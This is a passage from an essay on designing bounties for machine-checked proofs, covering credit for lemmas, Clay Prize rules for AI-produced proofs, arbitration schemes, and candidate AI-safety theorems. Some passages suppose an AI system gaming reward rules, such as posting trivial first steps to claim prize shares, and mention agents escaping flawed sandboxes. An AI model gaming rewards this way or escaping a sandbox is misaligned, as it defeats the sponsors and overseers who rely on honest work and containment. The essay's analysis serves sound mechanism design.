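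Whether it matters that a solver formalized someone else's published proof depends on what the sponsor wants to buy. A sponsor who needs a theorem in Lean has received it, and should pay in full as long as the solver credits the original. If the sponsor wanted new mathematics, the solver has only done the formalization, which would earn 30 per cent under Justin Sun's rules. The sponsor has to specify in the announcement which applies. The sponsor should also set a date after which new publications don't count, or a paper that appears the day after a solver commits could reduce the reward.

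Before posting a theorem, the sponsor should ask an AI system to search for existing proofs, which is much cheaper than paying a bounty for a theorem that has already been proved. A small reward, perhaps $200, for the first person to point out a published proof would turn up some that the search missed. If people disagree about whether an old result covers the posted theorem, someone can settle it by formalizing the old theorem in Lean and deriving the posted one from it, though that may be nearly as much work as claiming the bounty.

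If a prize pays only for the first Lean proof, anyone can take a proof that a mathematician has published on paper, have an AI system translate it, and collect the money. Mathematicians who know this will keep their proofs secret until they have a Lean version. Paying the discoverer and the formalizer separately removes most of the reason for secrecy, but a person then has to decide who discovered the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute can also consider including in an award people whose earlier insights the solution depends on.

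### Paying for lemmas

Bailey also asked what should happen when somebody proves a lemma that nobody requested, and it later turns out to be essential to several theorems with bounties. If each bounty goes to the first complete proof, the person who proved the lemma gets nothing. Solvers who expect this will keep useful lemmas private, and others will have to prove them again.

Fomin hoped that the market would solve part of the problem. Suppose a theorem carries a $10,000 prize, and a solver shows that it follows from an unproved lemma. The solver can offer $6,000 for the lemma and keep the remaining $4,000. This works if the step from lemma to theorem is hard. If it is easy, whoever proves the lemma can take the step too and claim the whole $10,000. They will accept $6,000 only if they think their chance of winning the full prize is below 60 per cent. If the step is trivial, the solver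 has to offer almost the full prize, which is reasonable because the lemma is almost all of the work. But Fomin conceded that this does not help with lemmas nobody anticipated.

A sponsor could instead divide the prize among the people whose lemmas the winning proof uses. Lean can list these lemmas, but a winner who doesn't want to share can copy a lemma into their own file under another name, or have an AI system prove it differently. The list is also a poor guide to importance, since a long proof may use hundreds of routine facts and one original idea.

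Lim and colleagues mention the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a joint gain. Each contributor receives the average amount they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If a $10,000 theorem needs two lemmas by different people, each lemma completes the proof in half of the orders, so each person gets $5,000. If one of them splits their lemma into two necessary parts and publishes these from separate accounts, there appear to be three contributors. Each account then receives $3,333, and the person with two accounts collects $6,667. The formula is fair if the sponsor knows who everyone is, but otherwise it has the same weakness as the audit platforms' rules.

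### Staking on partial progress

In the system Lim and colleagues propose, solvers can also publish proofs with gaps. In their example, a person starts to prove the sorting theorem by induction, which leaves two smaller statements to prove. An automated tool attempts both and proves the easier one. Time stamps on a blockchain record who contributed what, and a contract divides the reward when somebody fills the last gap. Other people can stake tokens on an unfinished proof that looks promising, and they receive part of the reward if it leads to a complete proof. The final prover earns more when the stakes are larger, and the stakes are meant to help solvers choose where to work.

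A kernel can check that the theorem follows from the remaining gaps, but it can't check whether reducing the theorem to those gaps is progress. Starting an induction takes one short command, and almost anyone would try it. If that step earned a share of the prize, an AI system could post the obvious first steps for every theorem on a list within minutes and wait for others to do the hard part.

Staking doesn't solve this, because the people with the best information can abuse it. A solver who has secretly completed a proof can stake heavily on that approach just before publishing, which shrinks the share of those who supported it when the outcome was uncertain. The proposal also lets token holders vote on which contributions are new and useful, and rewards those who vote with the majority. This gives voters a reason to guess how others will vote instead of reading the mathematics. Lim and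 colleagues acknowledge that the way the prize is divided must encourage solvers to share partial results immediately. They cite earlier research on how to do this, but don't settle on a rule of their own.

Another idea, which they take from the Qeditas project, is to let authors charge for the use of a lemma. A solver who finds the price too high can prove the lemma again, which may take very little effort with a good prover. The fee would discourage honest people from building on published work while doing little to restrain others.

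A sponsor who already has a plan for the proof can avoid most of these difficulties by posting the main lemmas as separate bounties. The statements are fixed in advance, so nobody has to judge how much each lemma contributed. The experiment with 393 priced theorems in *Agent Hunt* followed this pattern. However, the plan may fail. If a sponsor offers $2,000 for each of five lemmas and the last one turns out to be false, the sponsor may have spent $8,000 on useless results. The sponsor should post the most doubtful lemma first and offer the others only after somebody has proved it.

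If nobody planned a lemma, a sponsor can still pay its author afterwards. But someone has to understand the proof well enough to recognize the idea that made it possible, and solvers can't count on the money when they decide whether to publish.

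## Payout disputes and who decides them

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after Levent Alpöge released the Lean proof, the institute responded in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It raised no doubt about the proof's correctness but announced no decision on an award. The institute is waiting for "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, which it expects to be arduous to reach.

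*What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and "We haven't decided." The institute is also still discussing who deserves the credit, according to IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026).

Checks by Lean's kernels had established within about a day whether the proof was valid. People have to decide the remaining questions, and Clay's rules allow them a lot of time and discretion.

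### What Clay's rules require

The phrase "human understanding" does not occur in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute's board adopted in September 2018. Under these rules, the institute may award a prize only if a solution meets four conditions:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, has published it.
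2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. It has achieved general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide.
4. It answers the questions in the institute's official description of the problem.

The institute alone judges whether a solution meets the last two conditions. As evidence of acceptance, it may consider articles, conferences and awards devoted to the solution. It then decides whether the solution deserves detailed consideration and, if so, appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. After the committee reports, the institute can still decide to pay nothing. If it awards the prize, it pays the winner within 90 days of notifying them.

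The third condition seems to require human understanding of the proof. In its December statement, the Clay Mathematics Institute names correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" as the principles behind the rules. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann hypothesis because several kernels verified the proof, without knowing why it is true, but that doesn't seem to be enough for the institute. The institute can read the rules this way because they give it sole authority to interpret and even change them.

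The two-year wait begins when a journal publishes the proof, so it did not begin when the Lean files were released or certified. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that there was no formal paper when Alpöge announced the proof. An attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). If a journal published a proper account in December 2027, the institute could pay in December 2029 at the earliest. The institute may relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, and the Lean certificate is very good evidence of that. The rules provide no such exception to the two-year wait.

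Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute's decisions are final, and claimants can't appeal or demand an explanation. Its deliberations stay confidential for 50 years unless its boards agree to release them. The institute doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly, and it warns readers not to expect further guidance or advice. Refusing direct submissions spares it the kind of mail Edmund Landau received at Göttingen, where people sent him attempted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. The institute can refuse them because a plausible solution to one of its problems is, in the words of the rules, "effectively unmissable". A sponsor of obscure lemmas can't assume that anyone will notice a solution, so it has to accept submissions and be accountable for how it handles them.

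### Navier–Stokes, Perelman and earlier insights

Clay already had one AI proof to consider. On 8 September, OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version of it in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Versions A and B of the official problem state that fluid motion always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D. The rules accept an answer in either direction, but the company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

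The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried". Bridson also promised that it would be "absolutely rigorous", in an interview with the news agency AFP carried by eNCA (2026).

OpenAI's refusal leaves open whether somebody else should get the money. Under the rules, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on insights that others published earlier. It may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on the social network Mathstodon, imagined the prize going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research program, in the poster's view, had led to the solution. The rule mentions only including such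 people in the award, so it isn't clear that the institute could give them the whole prize.

The only Millennium Prize awarded so far also raised a question about credit. In 2010 the institute offered Grigori Perelman $1 million for proving the Poincaré conjecture, about eight years after he posted his first preprint. He turned it down and told the Russian news agency Interfax that the decision was unfair, because Richard Hamilton, who had developed the method Perelman used, had contributed no less than he had. A Lean version of the proof would not have resolved his objection, which was about how credit was divided. IT之家 reports that the institute later spent the money on supporting young mathematicians. Since a winner may refuse a prize, a sponsor should announce in advance what will happen to the money in that case.

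### Should a sponsor pay on verification alone?

A sponsor who only wants to know whether a theorem is true has little reason to wait two years before paying. Clay's waiting period gives mathematicians time to find mistakes, but kernels now do most of that checking in minutes. Williams (2026) argues in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it had failed. The delay also costs the solver money, since $1 million paid in two years is worth about $907,000 today at 5 per cent interest.

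General acceptance may also never come. Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts*, give the example of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. A significant number of experts consider one proposed proof correct, while a significant number of others consider it wrong or incomplete. Carré and colleagues blame such stalemates on the refereeing process, in which a referee can always request more detail, an author can always reply that the referee is nitpicking, and nobody has settled who bears the burden of proof. A sponsor who pays on verification puts that burden on the solver, who can meet it by submitting a file that the kernel accepts.

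Clay, however, created the prizes partly to encourage people to deepen human understanding of mathematics, and a proof that nobody can read does little for that. If it paid for such a proof now, it would give up whatever influence $1 million has over whether somebody writes a readable account. That influence may be small, since Bridson himself said on the mathematics channel Numberphile that mathematicians generally care less about money than about beauty and fair recognition.

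Clay also has no official Lean statement of its problems to check a proof against. This hardly matters for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had examined Mathlib's version long before the proof appeared. The gap matters more for the Navier–Stokes problem, whose four versions carry technical conditions on the fluid's initial motion and the forces acting on it. Somebody has to confirm that the Lean theorem includes exactly those conditions.

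Clay's procedure suits its purpose, but a sponsor who mainly needs a theorem shouldn't copy it. A sponsor who wants both a theorem and an explanation can pay for them separately. A $10,000 reward could pay $7,000 to the solver when the kernels accept the proof, and $3,000 to whoever writes an account that two named readers can follow. The solver then gets most of the money without waiting for a consensus.

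### When security researchers and companies disagree

Bug bounties produce more disputes than mathematics prizes because the company has to decide, for each report, whether the flaw is in scope and how serious it is. In 2019 Vasily Kravets reported that Steam, Valve's program for buying and running games, let an ordinary user of a Windows computer take full control of it. HackerOne's staff rejected the report as out of scope because the rules excluded attacks that required putting files on the victim's machine. Kravets published the flaw, and Valve banned him from its bounty program. After a public outcry, Valve admitted that turning him away had been a mistake and changed the rules to cover such flaws.

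In 2015, Wesley Wineberg broke into a server belonging to Instagram, which Facebook owns, and reported how he did it. Facebook paid him $2,500. Wineberg had also used access keys stored on the server to reach far more sensitive data, and he argued that this made the flaw worth much more. Facebook refused to pay for those later findings because copying its data went beyond what the program allowed. Both had a point, since a flaw's value depends on what an attacker could reach through it, but a researcher who goes far enough to find out may break the rules.

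Proof bounties avoid most arguments about severity because the sponsor fixes the price of each theorem in advance. Scope can still cause disputes if the sponsor misstates a theorem, just as Valve wrote a rule that did not match what it meant. Kravets could at least appeal to the public, which understood that taking over a computer is serious, but few people would follow a dispute about whether a Lean definition should include 0.

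Audit competitions have more formal appeals, partly because each ruling changes what everyone else earns. In 2023 the audit platform Sherlock gave reviewers 48 hours to contest the judging of a report. If an appeal failed, Sherlock deducted 10 USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, from the reviewer's next payout.

The $10 risked on an appeal is very little compared with the possible gain. At the payouts in Code4rena's Numoen audit, a reviewer whose report was grouped with four others might have gained about $4,750 by persuading the judges that it described a separate flaw. An appeal therefore pays on average if it has more than a 0.2 per cent chance of success. A $250 stake would raise that threshold to 5 per cent, but would also deter reviewers who are right but short of money.

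Figures on how often appeals against payout decisions succeed are hard to find. A sponsor of proof prizes should publish its own, with the reasons for each reversal. Solvers could then see whether an appeal is worth making, and a high reversal rate would show the sponsor that its first decisions are poor.

### Which disputes a checker can end

| Dispute | What or who can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the file prove the posted statement from the permitted axioms? | Comparator and the kernels |
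| Do two formal definitions mean the same thing? | Lean, if somebody proves them equivalent |
| Is the posted statement false? | Lean, if somebody disproves it |
| Which of two proofs came first? | A public record of fingerprints |
| Is the posted statement the one the sponsor meant? | A person who knows the subject |
| Does the proof depend on somebody else's idea? | A person who understands the proof |
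| Is the claimant allowed to collect? | The sponsor's rules and the law |

A checker can fail even at deciding whether a proof is valid, for instance if one kernel runs out of memory or a soundness bug turns up later. But anyone can examine the proof file, so the argument usually ends once somebody finds the cause. When the disagreement is about what the sponsor meant, there is no such file to examine, and the sponsor's own testimony doesn't help much because after a proof arrives the sponsor has a financial reason to remember meaning something else.

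Under Clay's rules, if somebody finds a counterexample to one of the conjectures, but the conjecture survives once that special case is excluded, the institute may pay the finder a small prize. The money comes from other funds, so the full $1 million remains available for the corrected problem. This prize resembles the reduced sum for a proof of a faulty statement, except that Clay sets the amount only after seeing the counterexample.

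### Escrow, automatic payment and arbitration

In escrow, a third party holds the reward until the solver meets agreed conditions. This reassures solvers that the money exists, but it doesn't settle who decides whether they have earned it. If the money goes back to the sponsor after 30 days unless the sponsor approves the payment, a dishonest sponsor can avoid paying by not responding. A better rule is to release the money to the solver after 30 days unless the sponsor files a specific objection, such as a soundness bug or an ineligible claimant.

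A smart contract can hold the money and release it without anyone's approval. Carré and colleagues describe the simplest kind, a bet between two people. Both send their stakes to the contract, which gets the result from an oracle, a data feed they have agreed to trust, and pays the winner. If the blockchain can check a proof, the contract needs no oracle. The server that ran Lean for Vadim Fomin's TheoremMarketplace was in effect an oracle.

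A contract can also follow its rules and still waste the sponsor's money. Mathcoin, a proposed market for mathematical claims, would have let users buy a token, initially priced at 0.5, that paid 1 unit if somebody proved a particular statement. Carré and colleagues point out that a user could post a trivial statement, buy the token at 0.5, prove the statement at once and collect 1. The profit would have come from a public fund meant to reward bets on important statements. A human paymaster would have stopped after the first few claims, but under Mathcoin's rules a user could have repeated the attack until the fund was empty. Mathcoin's designer knew of the attack, but Carré and colleagues found no satisfactory fix in the proposal.

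The sponsor can name a paid arbitrator when it announces the bounty, before either side knows who will benefit from the choice, to decide questions that need judgement. Suppose the arbitrator charges $300 an hour, a typical dispute takes five hours, and the loser pays the $1,500. That fee is reasonable for a $10,000 bounty but is three times the size of a $500 one. Small bounties need a cruder rule, such as always paying when the kernels accept the proof.

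Making the loser pay the arbitration fee does not fully protect the solver. A sponsor that wrongly refuses to pay $10,000 saves that amount if the arbitrator makes a mistake and loses $1,500 otherwise. Refusing is profitable on average if the chance of a mistake is above 13 per cent, or even lower if some solvers don't dispute the refusal. A sponsor that loses should also pay the solver a penalty. A $3,000 penalty would raise the threshold to 31 per cent. The escrow holder should keep enough to cover the penalty and the fee, or a solver could win and still not get paid.

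Some services replace the named arbitrator with a crowd. Kleros, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token and rewards those who vote with the majority. The random draw makes it hard to bribe a juror in advance. But a randomly chosen token holder probably can't tell whether a definition matches the one number theorists use. Jurors also have the same reason as the voters in Lim and colleagues' proposal to guess how the majority will vote. For a dispute about a formal statement, a mathematician whom both sides accept is a better choice.

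### A round of SPRIG

Carré and colleagues designed SPRIG (Smart Proofs via Recursive Information Gathering) to settle disputes over proofs that nobody has written out in full. A claimer posts an outline of a proof and stakes money on it. A skeptic who doubts a step pays to question it, and the claimer has to break that step into smaller ones. If the skeptic keeps asking, the steps eventually become small enough for a machine to check, and the result settles who was right.

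In a hypothetical round, a sponsor offers $10,000 for a theorem, and the rules allow two questions before the claimer has to give a machine-checkable proof.

1. The claimer posts five formal statements that together are supposed to prove the theorem, and stakes $1,000.
2. The skeptic doubts the fourth statement and pays $100 to question it.
3. The claimer has a week to respond, and breaks the fourth statement into three smaller ones.
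4. The skeptic thinks the second of these is false and pays another $100.
5. The claimer has reached the limit and must send a complete formal proof of that small statement.

The machine has to check only one small statement instead of the whole proof. If the checker accepts that statement, the claimer keeps the skeptic's $200. If the checker rejects it, or the claimer misses a deadline, the proof fails, and the skeptic gets back the $200 and takes the $1,000 stake. Real limits could be more generous. Carré and colleagues mention nine levels as an example.

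The stakes discourage frivolous questions. In this round the skeptic wins $1,000 or loses $200, so the skeptic profits on average only if the chance of a mistake is above one in six. But an honest claimer also has to be able to afford to answer. If the details cost $500 to write out, a malicious rival can spend $200 to make an honest claimer lose $300. Raising the fees to $500 in total would cover the claimer's cost, but the chance of a mistake would then have to be above one in three for the skeptic to profit on average.

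SPRIG also treats a proof as valid if nobody questions it in time. A cheat with a worthless outline wins $10,000 if no skeptic appears and loses $1,000 if one does, assuming that any skeptic finds the bad step. Cheating is therefore profitable on average if there is more than a 9 per cent chance that no skeptic appears. If half of all obscure claims go unexamined, the stake must be at least $10,000 to deter cheating, which few honest solvers could put up. Comparator doesn't have this weakness because it rejects everything that isn't fully proved, whether or not anyone challenges it.

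When Carré and colleagues wrote in 2021, complete formal proofs of research results usually took too much work to produce. AI systems have since made them much easier to produce, so a sponsor can normally insist on one and doesn't need the debate. SPRIG may still be useful for checking explanations. Someone claiming to have a readable outline of the Riemann proof could stake money on it and let readers question individual steps. That would give evidence that the outline is accurate, but Clay would still have to judge whether mathematicians understood it. The debate also can't detect that the top theorem is the wrong one, because every statement in the outline is formal.

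### Can an AI or its owner collect?

Clay's rules allow "any person" to receive a prize, except serving members of its two boards and people whom US tax law disqualifies (roughly, the institute's large donors, its managers and their close relatives). The rules don't define "person", but they allow the institute to divide a prize among several solvers "or their heirs", which suggests the drafters had human beings in mind. An AI system is not a legal person, so Claude can't collect a prize, but it is less clear whether Anthropic could.

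The institute would have to decide whether Alpöge solved the problem, given Claude's part in the work. IT之家 reports Alpöge as saying that Claude did brilliantly at the end, after Alpöge had steered it towards the right framework. Alpöge hasn't said whether to expect a claim for the prize.

The Navier–Stokes proof is no easier to attribute. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. Smithsonian Magazine describes a wider controversy over who deserves the credit. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI recognizes their priority on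 it. OpenAI writes that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models. A proof checker can't determine whether it did, and outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to investigate.

A sponsor who only wants a theorem can avoid disputes over authorship by paying the person or company that submitted the first valid proof, whatever system wrote it. If an employee and an employer both claim the money, or a user and the company that rented them the model, their contracts can settle the matter without the sponsor. The announcement should make clear that the payment recognizes submission, not authorship. A sponsor who also confers prestige, as Clay does, can't avoid the question of authorship so easily.

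The sponsor needs to know whom it is paying, because tax and sanctions laws can apply even when the proof can be checked without trusting the solver. A smart contract could send money to an AI agent's cryptocurrency account without identifying anyone, but if a court later ordered the money returned, there might be nobody to return it. A bounty should therefore require a legally responsible recipient. The sponsor should let solvers confirm that they can legally be paid before they spend $500 on an attempt.

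## Which safety-relevant statements could be posted

A sponsor who wants to use bounties for AI safety also has to find theorems whose proofs are worth paying for. The candidates differ mainly in how much work remains before anyone can write the challenge file.

| Subject | Example of a statement | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security software | A program in the sandbox never writes outside its own memory | Modelling the processor and operating system |
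| One particular neural network | Changing the last bit of one pixel never changes a class probability by more than 0.01 | Finding a proof for a network of useful size |
| Established alignment theory | A cautious decision rule does at most ten times the harm of the behaviour it starts from | Knowing whether the theorem matters in practice |
| Open alignment problems | An AI answers honestly whenever it knows the answer | Defining "honestly" and "knows" |

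### Software that AI security depends on

AI companies run agents inside sandboxes and encrypt the files that hold a model's weights. A flaw in the sandbox may let an agent out, and a flaw in the encryption library may let a thief in. People can often state exactly what such software must do. For a sandbox, a sponsor might post this:

*For every program p, every input and every step of a run inside the sandbox, if p writes to a memory address, that address lies in the region assigned to p.*

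The challenge file would contain this sentence in Lean, the sandbox's code, and a formal model of the processor that runs it. It would also need a second theorem, because a sandbox that runs nothing satisfies the first, just as a compiler that rejects every program satisfies Paradigm's statement. The second theorem could be that any program that stays inside its region gives the same results as it would without the sandbox.

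Statements about a cryptographic library can be much smaller. One might be that a function for adding two numbers modulo a large prime returns the correct sum for every pair of inputs and never overflows. The proof checker con-leche already has a correctness theorem, but Comparator, another checker, would be a good target too. The theorem would be that every submission Comparator accepts proves the challenge theorem from the permitted axioms.

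AI systems can already prove many theorems about software. The table draws on *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), and a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg announced in *GSAI Seminar March 2026* (Lummis, 2026).

| Tasks | Language | System | Result |
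|---|---|---|---|
| 600 proof tasks from industrial software | Lean | EasyProver, using Claude Fable 5 | 597 proved or refuted |
| 2,000 statements about translated Rust programs | Lean | EasyProver, using Claude Fable 5 | 1,054 proved |
| 849 tasks from eight verified Rust projects | Verus | The best of several combinations of models and agents | Over 80% solved |
| 660 theorems about seL4, a small operating-system kernel | Isabelle | AutoReal-Prover, a model with 7 billion parameters | 341 proved |
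| 65 proofs from the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek | Lean | GPT-5-mini | 17 reproduced |

The two lowest success rates come from small models, so the 2,000 Rust statements are a better guide to what a well-equipped solver could do. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent write Rust solutions to 2,356 programming puzzles, translated them into Lean, and kept the 2,045 whose translations gave the same outputs as the originals. A second agent wrote statements about these programs, and EasyProver had 30 minutes to prove or refute each one without changing it. Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a proof has to rule out overflow at every step, even where the true answer is always small. The second agent meant some of its statements to be false, so if the sample includes any of these, the success rate on true statements is higher than 53 per cent.

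These figures also depend on the language. In Ehrenborg's benchmark, AI models asked to write both a program and its proof succeeded 82 per cent of the time in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to large automated programs, while Lean needs a more explicit proof. Better tools can overcome this disadvantage. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reports a 62 per cent success rate in Lean on 77 tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash had achieved 40 per cent in Dafny and 8 per cent in Lean. A sponsor who doesn't trust the solvers should still prefer Lean, because the large programs behind Dafny and Verus give a cheat more places to look for a bug.

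The largest project so far did not use bounties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted the libraries' fuzz tests, which feed a program varied inputs to try to make it crash, into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

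This kind of statement suits bounties well because much the same definition of failure applies to every library. Experts can study that definition once, and a sponsor can then post hundreds of theorems that use it. But the property is modest, since a decryption function that never crashes would pass even if it always returned the wrong answer. Proving that code does its job requires a description of the job, which is why Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, used the published standard for the compression format.

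The proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a Linux process running a complete x86 program of a common type. A proof about the compiled program also removes the need to trust the compiler.

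Software changes, so a sponsor has to post a theorem about a fixed version and may need to pay again after each release. Updating a proof is usually less work than writing one, so a smaller reward might be enough. A sponsor with access to a proving system like Anthropic's may not need outside solvers. Bounties make more sense for theorems that system fails to prove, or for a sponsor who can write a good specification but has no prover.

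### Bounds on what one neural network does

In late 2021 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had been working on a PhD in software testing and verification before joining Anthropic, offered $1,000 for a proof about an image classifier. He doubted that theorem-proving would make advanced AI safe, and wanted to show how hard even a trivial case was. The classifier had to be an EfficientNet, a standard design, and recognize handwritten digits with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Contestants had to find the most that flipping the last bit of one pixel could change the probability of any digit. They had until 2023 to prove the answer, and could not run the network as part of the proof. He also offered to bet that nobody would manage this by 2025, or prove anything comparable about a model like GPT-3 by 2040.

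The last bit changes a pixel's brightness by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice. For a network with fixed weights, a formal version might be:

*For all images x and y that differ only in the last bit of one pixel, and for every digit d, the probabilities that the network gives d on x and on y differ by at most 0.01.*

The digit images have 784 pixels, so one can easily check this for a single image by running the network on the original and the 784 altered versions. But the statement covers every possible image, and there are 256⁷⁸⁴ of them, a number with 1,889 digits. A formal challenge therefore wouldn't need the rule against running the network, a rule that a kernel couldn't enforce anyway.

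One commenter thought it would be easy to get a bound from the weights by calculating the most that each layer could magnify a small change and multiplying the results. But the product grows very quickly. If each of 20 layers can double a change, together they can multiply it by about a million, so one brightness step of 1/255 might change the final scores by about 4,100. That is enough to take a probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the bound is useless, though true. Hatfield-Dodds later offered half the prize for a "non-trivial bound", a phrase that a formal challenge would have to replace with a number.

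He also insisted that the proof cover the rounded arithmetic that computers use, and Maxwell, another commenter, found a possible way to win by exploiting the rounding. Because the rules let contestants choose the weights, Maxwell proposed making the first layer multiply every pixel by a number so tiny that the computer rounds the result to zero for brightness values up to 127, and to the smallest positive number it can store for values from 128. Later steps scale that number up to 1, so the rest of the network receives a purely black-and-white image. Changing the last bit of a pixel can turn 126 into 127 or 128 into 129, but never 127 into 128, so this image stays the same and the largest possible change in the output is exactly zero.

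Hatfield-Dodds said he would happily pay if this worked, though it was unlike any safety proof people care about. Maxwell planned to write the code when there was time, if nobody had a better idea. The discussion contains no finished proof or payment. The idea shows a misformalization, even though the prize had no formal statement. The sponsor wanted to know whether people could prove things about ordinary networks, but the rules also allowed a network built to make the proof easy. Publishing the weights with the challenge would have ruled out such networks.

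Neural network verification has progressed since, mostly on easier questions. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest in which 13 tools worked on 3,618 problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and its problems ranged from changes to a single pixel of a given image to small changes to every pixel. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is more than a thousand times larger. The contest's two vision transformers, which are closer in design to a language model, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and classified only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

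Nearly all the image problems concern small changes to a given picture. Problems that cover every possible input involve much smaller networks. In one set, the solver must prove that a safety certificate for a control system is valid in every state the system can be in. The networks in this set have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. A sponsor could post such a statement now, and it would be useful to someone who builds controllers of that size.

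Training a network with verification in mind helps, but has drawbacks. One of the contest's image classifiers was right on 83.5 per cent of test images, and the leading tool could certify that the classifier stayed right under small changes for 66 per cent. The tool ran out of time on another 6.6 per cent, even with more than 16 minutes for each image.

None of this gives a sponsor the assurance that Comparator gives for a Lean theorem. If a tool finds an input that breaks the property, the organizers can check it by running the network. If a tool reports that the property holds, they accept the answer unless another tool finds a counterexample, which is the same difficulty Agora has with bounty hunters who answer "none". A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right at least 94 per cent of the time. One entrant, SobolBox,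 reports that some properties hold after searching for the extreme outputs without covering every input, and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". A bounty would need a Lean proof, or a certificate that a small verified program can check.

Rounding also remains a problem. Ladner and colleagues note that many tools implicitly assume exact arithmetic, while the contest's reference program rounds, so the result in a borderline case can depend on the software that runs the network. A formal challenge would have to specify every rounding step, and the theorem would then apply only to computers that round the same way.

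The gap between the theorem and its purpose is wider for language. One set of problems in the contest concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when asked. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, then a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides whether the sentence is such a question. The theorem is that the classifier gives the right answer for every list of numbers within a certain box. The theorem doesn't cover the language model, and a user may well phrase the question in a way that produces numbers outside the box.

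### Theorems of alignment theory

Researchers in alignment theory try to prove results about idealized agents without reference to any particular network. Some of these results are easy to state in Lean. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a decision rule for an agent whose goals may be slightly wrong. Instead of choosing the action that scores highest, it starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a careful person might take, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q. If q is 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. With Mathlib, a sponsor could post the core of the argument like this:

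```
theorem bounty {A : Type} [Fintype A]
    (base quant harm : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
    (harm_nonneg : ∀ a, 0 ≤ harm a)
    (quant_le : ∀ a, quant a ≤ base a / q) :
    ∑ a, quant a * harm a ≤ (∑ a, base a * harm a) / q := sorry
```

Here `base a` and `quant a` are the probabilities of action a under the base distribution and under the quantilizer. The last hypothesis limits how much more likely the quantilizer can make an action. The proof takes a few lines, so its prize should be small. The difficult questions are where to get a base distribution that is known to be fairly harmless, and what happens when an agent acts thousands of times. If a careful person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each action, the quantilizer's chance may be as high as one in 100,000. At that rate, a disaster would be more likely than not over 100,000 independent actions.

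Logical induction is a larger target. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that a computer can assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The formal statement would be that a computable assignment of this kind exists. Before posting it, the sponsor would have to define prices, traders and efficient computation in Lean. A paper proof already exists, so a bounty would pay for translating it into Lean, and an ordinary contract might do as well.

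Vanessa Kosoy's programme to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents has produced both theorems and open questions. In *Learning Theory*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds on the programme by asking whether someone can devise a language for describing possible environments, with a preference for simple ones, in which an agent can compute the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description.

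The question is interesting but not yet precise enough to post, because a solver could propose a language that describes only environments in which every action earns zero reward. Every plan is then equally good, and an agent can pick one immediately. To exclude this answer, the sponsor has to say how rich the language must be, which may be the hardest part of the research. Other questions on the institute's list are further from a formal statement, such as whether there is a learning rate at which training two AI systems to debate each other makes honesty the best strategy.

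### What the judges of alignment prizes had to decide
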